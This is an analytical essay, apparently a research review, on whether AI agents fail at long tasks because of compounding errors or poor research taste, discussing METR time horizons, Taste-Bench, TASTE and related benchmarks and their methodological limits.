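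Tasks do seem to differ in this way. According to METR's method page, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and always fails at another third. If attempts were independent and succeeded at the rate the half-life model predicts, six attempts at a task would all have the same result only about 3% to 7% of the time. For METR's data as a whole, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result 83% of the time, a figure Zhao cites. If the attempts were independent, this would happen about 60% of the time. Much of the time, then, an agent either can do a task or cannot, and random slips determine the result only in the remaining cases.

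Zhao uses these repeated attempts to test whether the risk stays constant during a task. If it does, succeeding twice at a one-hour task should be as hard as succeeding once at a comparable two-hour task. If the risk rises, the two-hour task should be harder, because its second hour is riskier than its first.

The results lean towards a rising risk. A constant or falling risk fits poorly for all five of the strongest models in METR's original data and for nine of the ten strongest in the newer data. But none of those ten models shows this poor fit when Zhao keeps only the tasks that METR timed on people. No model in either set shows clear signs of a falling risk.

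We would expect the risk to rise if errors compound, but also if a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent, whatever happens during the run. METR's data cannot separate these explanations, because no task in the suite appears at more than one length.

### What repair does

An agent's ability to correct its own errors greatly affects its chance of finishing a long task. Suppose a task takes 400 steps, and at each step the agent has a 1% chance of making an error that will ruin the task unless repaired. If it never repairs an error, its chance of finishing is 0.99^400, or about 2%. If it repairs nine errors in ten, the chance of a fatal error falls to 0.1% per step, and its chance of finishing rises to 0.999^400, or about 67%.

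| Share of errors the agent repairs | Chance of finishing 400 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Half | 13% |
| Eight in ten | 45% |
| Nine in ten | 67% |
| Ninety-nine in a hundred | 96% |

On a 40-step job, the agent that repairs nothing would finish 67% of the time, and the agent that repairs nine errors in ten would finish 96%. A short test could easily make the first look decent and the second only slightly better.

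The half-life model roughly fits the results, which Ord took as a hint that agents recover badly from their mistakes. People seem to do better. In METR's original data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant risk of failure, their success rate would fall to about 0.4% at twelve hours, but it was still above 20%. They may have been better at correcting mistakes, or the data may mix strong and weak performers, which would make the success rate fall more slowly with task length, as mixing easy and hard tasks does.

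Sinha and colleagues also found that models were more likely to make a mistake when the text in front of them already contained their own earlier mistakes, an effect they call self-conditioning. They tested this with a running-total task that supplied the plan and all the facts. Larger models were no less prone to the effect, but models that reasoned before answering were less affected. For an agent with this weakness, catching errors early also helps prevent later ones.

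This effect may not carry over to research. A research agent's context fills up with failed experiments and abandoned ideas, but a failed experiment is not necessarily a mistake, and a model that copies its own arithmetic errors may have no trouble with a log of accurately reported negative results. Research agents also usually run with reasoning turned on, which should weaken the effect.

A harder problem with using repair to explain failures in research is that catching an error can itself take judgment. A crash is easy to notice, but an agent that drops a good hypothesis after a test on forty examples has to realize on its own that forty were too few. Drawing the right conclusion from a result is part of research taste, so the "nine in ten" in the calculation partly measures taste.

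Defenders of the view can reply that every kind of long work needs checking. An accountant who notices that a total looks too large is also exercising judgment, and nobody calls that research taste. This reply is fair, but it changes the claim. If agents repair nearly all their coding errors but few of their errors of interpretation, they have a particular weakness that long projects magnify, not an equal weakness at all long tasks. Suppose a project contains 20 judgments, and a mistake in any of them would ruin it. A researcher who gets each judgment right 97% of the time and an agent that gets each right 90% of the time would be hard to tell apart on any single judgment, but the researcher would succeed on about 54% of such projects and the agent on about 12%.

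### Making tasks longer on purpose

One way to avoid the problem with METR's data is to lengthen a given task. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) does this for tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. It defines a task's length as the smallest number of actions that would complete it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200, for instance, has a length of eight, however many actions an agent actually takes.

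The researchers lengthened the operating system and database tasks by adding required steps, such as a permission check or another data filter. They lengthened the website and robot tasks by joining separate tasks into one. They then collected more than 3,100 attempts by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.

Success fell with length in every setting, but the length at which agents failed varied widely. An agent controlling a robot could reliably move one colored cube but fail completely when a task needed three actions in a row. Web agents handled similar numbers of steps well. This variation counts against a single half-life for all kinds of work.

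Wang and colleagues also had a language model sort the failures by cause into seven overlapping kinds: misreading the environment, misunderstanding the instructions, false assumptions, bad planning, the build-up of earlier errors, limited memory, and forgetting a constraint. They checked the sorting against human labels on 40 attempts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the human annotators agreed with each other at 0.61 and with the model at 0.84. As tasks got longer, failures of planning and memory came to dominate.

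The growth of memory failures is good evidence for the view, because an agent that forgets a constraint late in a long task would presumably have respected it in a short one. It is less clear whether planning failures support the view. One agent deleted a database backup before it had finished moving the data. Another, looking for the answer with the most votes, never switched the page from "New" to "Top". These look like poor decisions, and Wang and colleagues say that planning errors also occur in short tasks. They add that a forgotten constraint can cause a bad plan, in which case a better way of tracking constraints would help more than training in planning.

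Stretching tasks has its own limits. An agent that succeeds at a single job 90% of the time will complete five in a row only 59% of the time, even if it is no worse at the fifth than at the first. METR would not count five separate jobs as one long task in any case. Inserted steps add new conditions and decisions, so the longer versions are also more complicated. Neither method keeps the difficulty of each step fixed while changing only the length.

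### Office work at Epoch AI

If agents are weak at long tasks in general, they should also struggle with ordinary professional work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports how six models did on eleven realistic tasks based on jobs at Epoch AI, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to human work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. An earlier attempt by one researcher to hand over some of his own tasks had failed on every one, so this was a clear improvement.

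In November, Hong (2026) tested six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two in the title, which have the highest scores on Epoch's index of general AI capability.

These results show that models also fall short of professional standards in work well outside the laboratory, so their trouble isn't unique to research. They provide much less evidence about the effect of task length. Hong and colleagues stress that the tasks require a model to gather context, use tools and deal with complexity, but a job that takes one afternoon can require all of these. Several of the tasks also call for some kind of taste, so someone who thinks that agents lack judgment could point to a dull graphic or a badly planned project and cite the same results as evidence.

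### What else grows with human time

The main objection to the view is that a task can take people a long time for many reasons. It may have many steps, but it may also be difficult, messy or vaguely defined. When an agent does worse on tasks that take people longer, any of these could be the cause.

Nguyen and Fithian compared how long tasks take people with how hard they are for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 models. Over most of the range, tasks that take people longer are steadily harder for AI, but difficulty barely increases between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A constant risk of failure per minute of human work would not produce this plateau.

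The kind of task can also change with length. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet never succeeded at tasks of two to four hours, but that this result was based on six tasks, most of them cybersecurity contests. AI companies were cautious about that skill in early 2025 because it could be misused. The model may have failed because its developer had held back on cybersecurity, and a company could have lengthened its model's measured horizon just by training on such contests.

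Agents also do worse on messier tasks, according to METR, which found that their performance dropped substantially when graders judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with data that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside the companies. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's, for matching models. If human time were what made tasks hard for agents, the horizons should be about the same.

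The exact ratios deserve some caution because Naam had to infer the METR-style horizons from scores on a different index, and because an 80% threshold is very sensitive to tasks that no agent could do. If a fifth of a company's tasks were impossible, for example because of a missing password, an agent could not exceed 80% however short the tasks were. Critics have raised this problem with Naam. Still, many tasks would have to be impossible to close a gap of that size.

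Agents also succeed at some very long tasks, so length alone evidently does not make them fail. Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 tasks in METR's suite that take people more than eight hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* adds that agents have written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the agents' measured horizons suggested.

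Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that a compiler either translates a test program correctly or it doesn't, so the agent can find most of its errors within minutes and fix them before they spread. The recovery calculation shows how far an agent with an ordinary error rate can get this way. On this account, agents fail at long tasks when they don't notice their mistakes, and mistakes are harder to notice in a research project than in a compiler. This version of the view is stronger, but it attributes the weakness to difficulty noticing mistakes without outside help rather than to length itself.

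The results on the new judgment tasks in METR's November update are hard to explain even on this version of the view. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They also designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Designing an evaluation may well be a long task in which early mistakes go unnoticed, but scoring an argument gives an agent far less to lose track of than writing a compiler does.

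## The view that taste is itself a long-range ability

The first two explanations treat choosing a direction and getting through a long project as separate abilities. On the third view they overlap, because choosing a direction means predicting how long the work will take, what it will show, and what the result will make possible. Pan and colleagues, who give the clearest statement of this view, define an agent's taste as its ability to make good long-horizon decisions. One of their examples compares clean code with hasty code that passes the same tests on the day an agent writes it. The advantage of the clean code appears only later, when every further change is easier.

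Looking ahead differs from long-horizon coherence, which is mostly the ability to keep track of work already done. A chess player may see ten moves ahead at the start of a game and still blunder from tiredness in the fifth hour. If taste is foresight, how often an agent chooses badly should depend on how far off the consequences are, not on how long the agent has been working.

Taste also depends on execution because the best direction depends on who will carry it out. Suppose an ambitious experiment is worth 10 if completed, and a modest one is worth 4 and almost certain to be completed. An agent that could complete the ambitious experiment 90% of the time should choose it, since its expected value is 9. If the agent could complete it only 30% of the time, the expected value would fall to 3 and the modest experiment would be the better choice. The agents in the shadow evaluations retreated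 from bold hypotheses to safer ones, and some of that retreat may have been sensible for agents that execute long projects badly.

*Research Taste Exercises*, an essay of advice for researchers, notes that it often takes months to find out whether a research idea is good, so a human researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback on their taste each year. The same delay makes taste hard to test in agents.

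### How Taste-Bench turns finished runs into questions

Pan and colleagues avoid the delay by using finished runs. They look for decision forks, points in a run where several directions are open and one leads to a better outcome. Their benchmark, Taste-Bench, has 502 questions, each built on one fork, with 390 from software engineering and 112 from AI research. The model under test is given the task, the log of the work up to the fork, and short descriptions of two directions, and must choose between them without seeing what happened afterwards.

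Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used experienced researchers' preferences to score models' judgments of whole research proposals. Pan and colleagues instead used what happened after each fork to determine the right answer. Their engineering forks come from 2,677 runs by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 agents on programming tasks. Their research forks come from 1,132 runs that METR had published, by older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5.6 Sol read the runs and proposed forks of two kinds.

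For a parallel fork, Sol compared a successful attempt at a task with a failed one and looked for the point where they diverged. In one task, agents had to repair a language model with a corrupted embedding matrix, the table of numbers that represents word fragments. One attempt retrained only the table, which cut the model's loss, a measure of its error, from about 10.5 to 7.4. The other kept multiplying the whole table by different factors in search of a better scale, which only got the loss down to 10.1.

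For a detour fork, Sol needed only one run, in which an agent took one direction, failed, and recovered by taking another. One agent, looking for a formula, had worked out that the missing part depended on a variable, X3. It tried straight-line functions of X3, which failed, then tried the other permitted functions until it found that the cosine fitted. The question stops just before the mistake, so the model under test has to recognize the better direction sooner than the agent did. Sol had to quote the lines where the agent chose the first direction, failed, changed course and succeeded. Software then checked that the quotes were real and in the right order.

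In the notation of Pan and colleagues, h is the log up to the fork, c₁ and c₂ are the two directions, and U is a measure of success, such as a test result or a score. A model with good taste picks the direction with the higher expected outcome, E[U | h, c]. Nobody knows the expected outcomes, so the label uses the recorded ones:

y = arg max U(Eᵢ), for i = 1 or 2,

where Eᵢ is the evidence from the work that followed direction i.

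Four other models then filtered the questions. They first saw only the two descriptions, and Pan and colleagues discarded a question as trivial if all four picked the winner. The models then saw the complete record, including how each direction turned out, and the researchers kept a question only if all four agreed with its label. Sol had proposed 4,657 forks. Its own checks reduced these to 1,809, and the two filters left 502.

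Many models favor an option because of its position, so each model answers every question twice, with the options in both orders, and gets credit only if it is right both times. A model that guesses independently each time will score 25% (½ × ½), and one that always picks the first option will score zero.

### How the models scored

GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest of the 14 models on Taste-Bench, with 59.7% (the average of its engineering and research scores), and GPT-5.5 was just behind. The models only have to choose, so they can't lose marks for bugs, crashes or an exhausted budget, which separates their judgment from their own execution. They also read the log in one go, with no earlier session to forget. Their errors are therefore hard to explain by the view that agents are weak at long tasks, since that view attributes errors to a model's own long runs.

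Scores fell steeply as the deciding evidence moved further into the future:

| When the better direction becomes clear | Questions | Mean of 14 models | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decisive fact is already in the log | 158 | 62.3% | 79.7% |
| Hints in the log are enough together | 219 | 42.9% | 57.5% |
| After the next observation | 56 | 31.5% | 44.6% |
| After a local check or further work | 69 | 21.0% | 21.7% |

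We would expect this fall if taste were foresight, but some of it comes from how the questions were categorized. GPT-5.5 sorted them after seeing the correct answers, according to how much of the future an observer would need to see. Questions with a decisive fact already visible were bound to be easier. The questions in the last row also require looking less far ahead than they seem to. A quick check, such as a single unit test, would have settled 56 of the 69. Only 13 needed substantial further work, so Taste-Bench provides little evidence about choices whose benefits take days to appear.

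For the best models, the 21% in the last row is probably worse than guessing. Sol gave the same answer in both orders on 448 of the 502 questions. A model that consistent would score about 45% if its preferences were unrelated to the outcomes. If Sol was as consistent on the hardest questions as elsewhere, it picked the losing direction both times on about two-thirds of them, which suggests that something made that direction look better.

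Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest made little difference to accuracy, which fell by 0.2 percentage points for Sol and rose by 2.2 points for a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Both models reasoned longest on the hardest questions, and Pan and colleagues infer that the evidence needed to answer them wasn't in the log yet. Research may be an exception, since Luna's score on the research questions rose from 43.8% to 54.5%, and Jaffe and Sherburn report a contrary finding on extra reasoning in TasteVal.

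Pan and colleagues also compared the scores with those on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test in which agents fix real bugs. The correlation across 11 models was 0.63, so Taste-Bench does not measure only coding ability. But with so few models, the 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 0.89.

### Short-sightedness in short tasks

Models can be short-sighted even when a task takes only a few steps. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six models in a simulated household, in runs of at most 30 actions. Three were decision models, which pick from a list of options and give each a probability instead of writing text. The other three were general language models with reasoning turned off.

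One of the decision models, JEV, completed 71% of the tasks with two goals it could meet in either order, such as putting two pencils in a drawer. When one goal had to come first, such as heating a mug before putting it on a table, it completed 15%. If it was at the table with a cold mug, it usually put the mug down instead of heating it first.

JEV could heat a mug, but in situations like this one, where an easier goal was also present, it gave only 14.6% of its probability to steps towards the goal that had to come first. When Liu and colleagues removed the easier goal and left everything else the same, the figure rose to 77.6%. A general reminder to think about dependencies made little difference to any of the six models.

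The same models judged such steps better when they were also given the rest of the run. In one recorded run, JEV scored opening the microwave at 0.20 when given only the steps up to that point, and at 0.76 when also given the later ones.

In these errors, the models chose an easy gain over a step that would have helped later, as the long-range view predicts. Bad luck cannot explain the errors, because the need to heat the mug was foreseeable, and forgetting cannot explain them, because the full goal was in front of the model at every step. The same preference for easy gains might also explain why the best models leaned towards the losing direction on the hardest Taste-Bench questions. However, research agents normally reason before they act, and models that reason may make this mistake less often.

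### Bad judgment and bad luck

Taste-Bench is less able to distinguish poor judgment from an outcome that nobody could have foreseen. Suppose that agents succeed 70% of the time in direction A and 50% in direction B, so A is the better choice. Suppose also that we run many pairs of agents, one in each direction, and keep only the pairs in which one succeeds and the other fails, as Pan and colleagues do for parallel forks. A succeeds and B fails in 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% of all pairs, and the reverse happens in 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%. A therefore wins 35 of every 50 pairs that remain, or 70%. In the other 30%, the label marks the worse direction as correct, so a model with perfect taste would get the question wrong.

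| A succeeds | B succeeds | A wins, among pairs with opposite outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 60% |
| 70% | 50% | 70% |
| 90% | 80% | 69% |
| 90% | 50% | 90% |
| 90% | 10% | 99% |

If every fork were like the one in the second row, nobody could be expected to score above 70%, and the best model's 59.7% would look fairly good.

Single runs depend heavily on chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents, repeating each task ten times under identical conditions. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a typical attempt. In five attempts, it would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time. Repeated attempts at the same task usually began to differ within the first few percent of the text.

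Those early differences are a problem for parallel forks, which are supposed to compare attempts that were equivalent until the fork. The typical fork comes 35 steps into an engineering run and 56 steps into a research run. By then the two attempts may differ in ways that affect the result but are unrelated to the choice.

The filtering deals with some of this. Sol had instructions to reject a fork if the gap in outcomes came mostly from luck, a crash, a typo or generally better execution, and it had to quote later evidence that connected the choice to the result. That should remove the crudest accidents. The second filter helps much less, because the four judges saw whether each direction had passed and what it had scored before saying which had produced the better outcome. If the worse direction won by luck, careful judges would still all choose it.

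The first filter could even make the labels worse. Suppose there are 100 forks with success rates of 70% and 50%, and in half of them the better direction looks better to all four judges. In that half, the filter drops the 35 questions in which the better direction won and keeps the 15 in which it lost. It keeps all 50 questions in the other half, of which 35 have the right label and 15 the wrong one. Of the 65 questions left, 30 have the wrong label, so a model with perfect taste would score 54%.

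Sol's checks should keep real forks from being this bad, but the filter favors surprising answers. In the parallel engineering group, the judges picked the winner from the descriptions alone in 76% to 86% of the forks that Sol proposed, but in only 35% to 64% of those that survived the filter. The filter removed many of the questions in which the attractive option had won, which gives a second explanation for the best models' preference for losing directions.

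For each of 100 questions, two reviewers first said which direction they would choose, then read summaries of what had happened and said which decision had been better. Pan and colleagues report only the second answers. After they excluded 28 cases in which a reviewer had no clear preference, 170 of the remaining 172 answers agreed with the labels. The first answers would have shown how well experts can choose without hindsight, and so could have shown how predictable the outcomes were.

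Knowing the result also changes how people judge a decision. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, asked 692 people to rate decisions in medical scenarios, and participants rated the same decision higher when it had turned out well. So although the 98.8% agreement is good evidence that the labels match the recorded outcomes, it is poor evidence that the winning choices were wise.

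Researchers in other fields have faced the same problem. *Gather or Act?* (2026) concerns people who defend computer-controlled physical systems and must choose between investigating an incident further and acting at once. It contrasts hindsight labels, which score an action by the true cause of the incident, with belief labels, which score it by what the evidence supported at the time. Hindsight labels can never show that a well-timed investigation was the best move, because someone who already knew the cause would have no reason to investigate.

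Taste-Bench has a similar limitation because it makes the model choose between two directions without gathering more evidence. On 112 of its questions, one more observation or a quick local check would have settled the matter, and a sensible researcher would often have done that first.

### Measuring the chance of success directly

The obvious remedy for lucky labels is to run each direction many times. In the 70% and 50% example, with 20 runs in each direction, the better direction would have more successes about 93% of the time, excluding ties. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) did something similar for coding agents in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They restarted an agent from many points in each of 47 failed runs, about 331 restarts per run, and measured how often it then succeeded.

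The chance of success usually fell most sharply about 28% of the way through the run. Often the agent had just adopted a wrong diagnosis while reading the code, before it had changed anything. This supports the view that taste is a long-range ability, because the harmful choice came well before the visible failure.

But in 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half of the loss. The chance of success fell over many steps, as it would if errors were compounding, so a test built from decision forks would miss most of what went wrong in those runs.

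Shen and colleagues also asked four strong models to find the first mistake by reading the logs. Only 7 of their 188 answers named the step where the chance of success fell most. Sol's task in building Taste-Bench was easier because it could compare a failure with a success, but it also located the decisive moment by reading. Nobody has yet checked its choices by restarting agents from the Taste-Bench forks.

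### Choosing the moments to test

The way a test selects its moments can affect the result as much as the models' taste does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test much like the detour questions, built from its own researchers' sessions. Anthropic found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A version of Claude that could see how the session had ended compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and the later Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

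Anthropic then repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The same models can look better or worse than skilled researchers depending on which moments the test includes.

Detour forks have the opposite bias, because each one is a moment when an agent chose badly. The 14 models averaged 35.9% on the engineering detours and 58.1% on the parallel engineering forks. A Taste-Bench score therefore does not measure how often an agent chooses well in an ordinary project, where many choices are easy and the agent gets most of those right.

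### Training foresight with hindsight

If the outcomes were mostly luck, training on them should not help with new tasks. Pan and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model. One copy saw the right answer to each engineering question and wrote out its reasoning, and a second copy learned to reproduce that reasoning without seeing the answer. On questions from tasks it had not trained on, the second copy scored 47.9%, compared with 30.0% for the original model.

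The student then advised an agent on 41 programming tasks. For each fork that Pan and colleagues had found in earlier runs of a task, the agent received a note with the direction the student recommended and the one to avoid. The agent solved 14.6% of the tasks without advice, 33.7% with the student's advice, and 39.0% when every note was correct.

Better choices probably account for much of this gain, but the notes also described where earlier runs had gone wrong and required the agent to test its work before submitting. None of the three conditions included those warnings without the recommendations. The gain also depends on knowing the forks beforehand, and an agent starting a new research project does not know them.

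Liu and colleagues obtained a similar result in the simulated household. JEV, which had completed only 42.9% of the tasks itself, scored another model's actions after each run. Training with those scores raised the other model's success rate to 82.9%, compared with 72.8% for training on outcomes alone. The gains were largest on tasks where one goal had to come before another, so a model that plans poorly can still help another model learn some planning ability by scoring its actions afterward.

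The student's improvement on Taste-Bench is the best reason to think that many of the benchmark's outcomes were foreseeable, because a model cannot learn to predict pure luck. But if the filtering left too many questions in which the attractive option turns out worse, a student could also raise its score on new tasks by learning to reject whatever looks best. Testing the student on forks that had not gone through the first filter would show how much of the gain is real foresight.

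## How models judge research proposals when no long project is involved

If agents choose badly only because projects are long, a model should judge a single proposal as well as an expert does. The model reads a few pages, thinks and answers, so no errors carry over from earlier steps, and everything relevant fits easily in the context window. A model that still does worse than an expert must have some weakness besides trouble with long tasks.

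Such a test needs a right answer, but nobody can look up whether a research proposal is good. Researchers have instead used expert preferences, the journal that published the work, citation counts, or what the field published next. A sound judgment can be scored as a mistake under any of these measures.

### Predicting which proposal researchers prefer

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) presents a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. For each pair, a model must pick the proposal that an experienced researcher scored higher. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, each roughly 280 words long, in response to questions such as how to anticipate attacks that current tests do not cover.

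Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. At first they hardly agreed. When one researcher preferred one of two proposals, another shared the preference 53% of the time. They then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Agreement with researchers outside the conversation rose to 68%, but only for judgments the first researcher reported being strongly confident in. The discussion seems to have done more than cancel out noise, since averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%. In the transcripts, 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about what would work, 21% from different weights on importance, novelty and feasibility, and 17% from someone misreading the proposal.

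For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only judgments made after discussion, with strong confidence and a gap of at least two points between the two scores. They estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, with 60%, and was the only one whose score would be hard to get by chance. At its lowest reasoning setting, it scored 48%. GPT-5.6 Sol, which leads Taste-Bench, scored 48% even at its highest setting.

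This looks like good evidence against length as the whole explanation, but much of the gap comes from 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question:

| Pairs | Fable 5, question shown | Fable 5, question hidden | Other researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 pairs answering different questions | 69% | 61% | 76% |
| 18 pairs answering the same question | 31% | 47% | 82% |

The instructions told both researchers and models to judge the ideas rather than how well they answered the question, but the models often ignored this. On pairs that answered the same question, the models' explanations relied mainly on fit with the question 42% of the time, compared with 5% on the other pairs. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models on the 18 pairs by an average of 17 percentage points. The models ignored this instruction in a prompt of only a few pages. Some of the lapses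 in long runs may therefore also have little to do with length, although ignored instructions looked like a symptom of long runs in the shadow evaluations.

The comparison with experts also depends on whether the experts work alone or confer. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one reader objected that the researchers could talk to each other before giving a final answer and the models could not. One of the benchmark's creators agreed that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. For proposals answering different questions, researchers' strongly confident judgments with a two-point gap matched other researchers' judgments 59% of the time before discussion and 79% after. A researcher working alone may therefore be no better than Fable 5 at judging these proposals. Another reader calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes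 on each proposal, and noted that the models could not search the web.

The labels also depend heavily on a few people and proposals. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, and four proposals appear ten times each. Without those four, 52 pairs remain, on which Fable 5 scores 62% and researchers about 70%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Scores also depend on how the task is worded. The standard prompt asks the model to predict a particular researcher's verdict. When Baig and colleagues instead asked for the model's own judgment, Claude Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, Fable 5 stayed at 60%, and Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 52% to 46%.

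Agreement is a different thing from being right. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that the label and the other researchers each identify it with the same independent probability p. They will then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²,

which equals 77% when p is about 87%. On these assumptions, a model that always knew the better proposal would score 87%. But researchers can also agree because they share the same fashions, in which case even a very high rate of agreement would not show that they were right.

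In December 2025, Baig and colleagues also entered two model-written proposals in a real competition for a research fellowship, alongside proposals from professional researchers. The selectors did not notice that a model had written them, and ranked one 37th out of 74 and the other last. People had picked these two from 40 the model had written, so even the 37th place depended partly on human taste.

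### Grading ideas by the journals that published them

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) reduced recent articles to short pitches containing only the research question and the theory behind it. Models then had to sort the pitches into four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited". The correct tier depended on the standing of the journal that had published the article. For management research, the researchers also recruited journal editors and editorial board members to do the same task.

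| Who sorted the 120 management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| 11 frontier models, on average | 31.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of them | 38.8% |
| 48 editors and board members, on average | 36.2% |
| Majority vote of those experts (89 pitches without a tie) | 41.6% |
| Four models trained on journal decisions | 55.0–59.2% |

The frontier models scored close to chance, but the experts did not do much better, and the best model beat the average expert. If task length were the models' only problem, we would expect them to do about as well as experts on a short task, and here they nearly do. This is weak support for that view because a test on which everyone does badly has little power to show a difference.

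The near-chance scores also understate how well the models compare ideas. Six of the eleven models never used the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier. A grader that ranked every pitch perfectly but placed each one a tier too high, except those already in the top tier, would score only 25%. When Gong and colleagues showed models two pitches at a time and asked which was better, three frontier models chose the one from the higher-tier journal 74% to 79% of the time. An agent choosing between two directions needs this kind of comparison more than it needs an absolute grade.

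Gong and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further for one job) on 4,479 management pitches labeled with their tiers. The best result came from a small model, Qwen3-4B, after about an hour of training on one GPU. Fine-tuning also raised GPT-4.1's score on the paired comparisons from 76.0% to 84.3%. The training taught the models which ideas good journals had accepted, so the original models were missing that knowledge, or at least weren't using it. It gave them no extra memory and no practice at long tasks.

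More reasoning did not improve GPT-5.5's score. Across all eight fields studied, it scored 31.2% with a high reasoning setting and 32.3% with reasoning turned off. This differs from Fable 5's improvement on TASTE, perhaps because a model can reason its way to a flaw in an experimental plan more easily than to a field's unwritten standards.

The trained models may have learned something narrower than quality, such as which topics and phrasings top journals favor. Gong and colleagues reply that untrained models would have done better if surface cues were enough, but an untrained model may detect the cues without having learned which tier they go with. Shortening the pitches and removing much of their theoretical framing was a better test. GPT-4.1's score fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but the smaller GPT-4.1-nano's fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, so at least the smaller model seems to have relied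 heavily on the longer wording.

A journal's decision also depends on data, methods and results, which the pitches leave out, so nobody could predict every decision from the idea alone. Gong and colleagues call the tiers a proxy rather than a measure of true merit, and warn that models trained on them may inherit journals' preference for incremental work. Their evidence comes only from the social sciences, where standards may be quite different from those in AI research.

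*TastyBench*, an early test from 2025, used citations instead. Models compared 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models, and their rankings were checked against how fast each paper gained citations over 15 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did about equally poorly. Even with the full introductions and methods sections, which often hint at the results, Gemini's ranking had a correlation of only 0.525 with the citation ranking. The test had no human baseline, and citations may reflect famous authors or large computing budgets. All the papers had also succeeded well enough to be published and cited at least 20 times, so the test could not measure whether a model can recognize an idea that will fail.

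### Anticipating what a field will publish

Choosing between two proposals is easier than thinking of a good one. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents search a collection of papers from 2025 or earlier and then write proposals. The researchers compared these proposals with papers published from January to August 2026 in the same four areas, which included code generation and automated research.

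The comparison covers five parts of an idea: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Rarer matches count for more. If a share p of the human papers match a similar human paper on some part, that part has the weight

w = −log₂ p,

so a part on which half the papers find a match has a weight of 1, and a part on which one in sixteen do has a weight of 4. Human papers do not overlap much either, scoring between 10.5% and 13.9% against one another. The agents averaged only 18% of that human level on ideas, and 26% on the choice of papers to cite.

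The agents did better on broad directions than on concrete approaches. In automated research, agents that ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and could see one another's proposals covered nearly all the tasks and methods in the human papers, but only about half of the combinations of task and method and almost none of the concrete approaches. When Zhong and colleagues assigned each agent a topic, the proposals matched 3.4% of the human papers on the problem and 0.4% on the approach.

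Part of this contrast is unrelated to AI, because approaches are more specific than problems and so match less often. The human papers matched one another on the problem 19.1% of the time and on the approach 4.5% of the time. Relative to those rates, DeepSeek's agents were still weaker on approaches, but Llama 4 Scout's agents stayed at roughly a third of the human level on every part. The finding that agents can pick problems but not approaches therefore fits DeepSeek's agents better than Llama 4 Scout's.

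A different approach can also be sensible. One human paper addressed the time that some models waste loading specialized components called experts by retraining the model to reuse experts it had loaded recently. An agent given the same problem proposed predicting which experts the model would need and loading them in advance. That proposal counts as a miss on approach, but nobody has shown that it would work less well.

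Zhong and colleagues ran a blind review in which eleven reviewers assessed 192 documents, half of them human papers. Proposals that matched a human paper trailed the papers by 15 points out of 100 on expected success, and proposals without a match trailed by 26. They conclude that the unmatched proposals were mostly weaker ideas rather than missed opportunities. This is plausible, but both groups trailed the papers by the same 11 points in overall rating. The comparison on expected success is also uneven, because the human papers were written by people who already knew what had worked.

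Across models, the number of human ideas matched is a poor guide to the quality of the proposals. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but got the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer and got 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5. This may be because vague proposals are easier to match.

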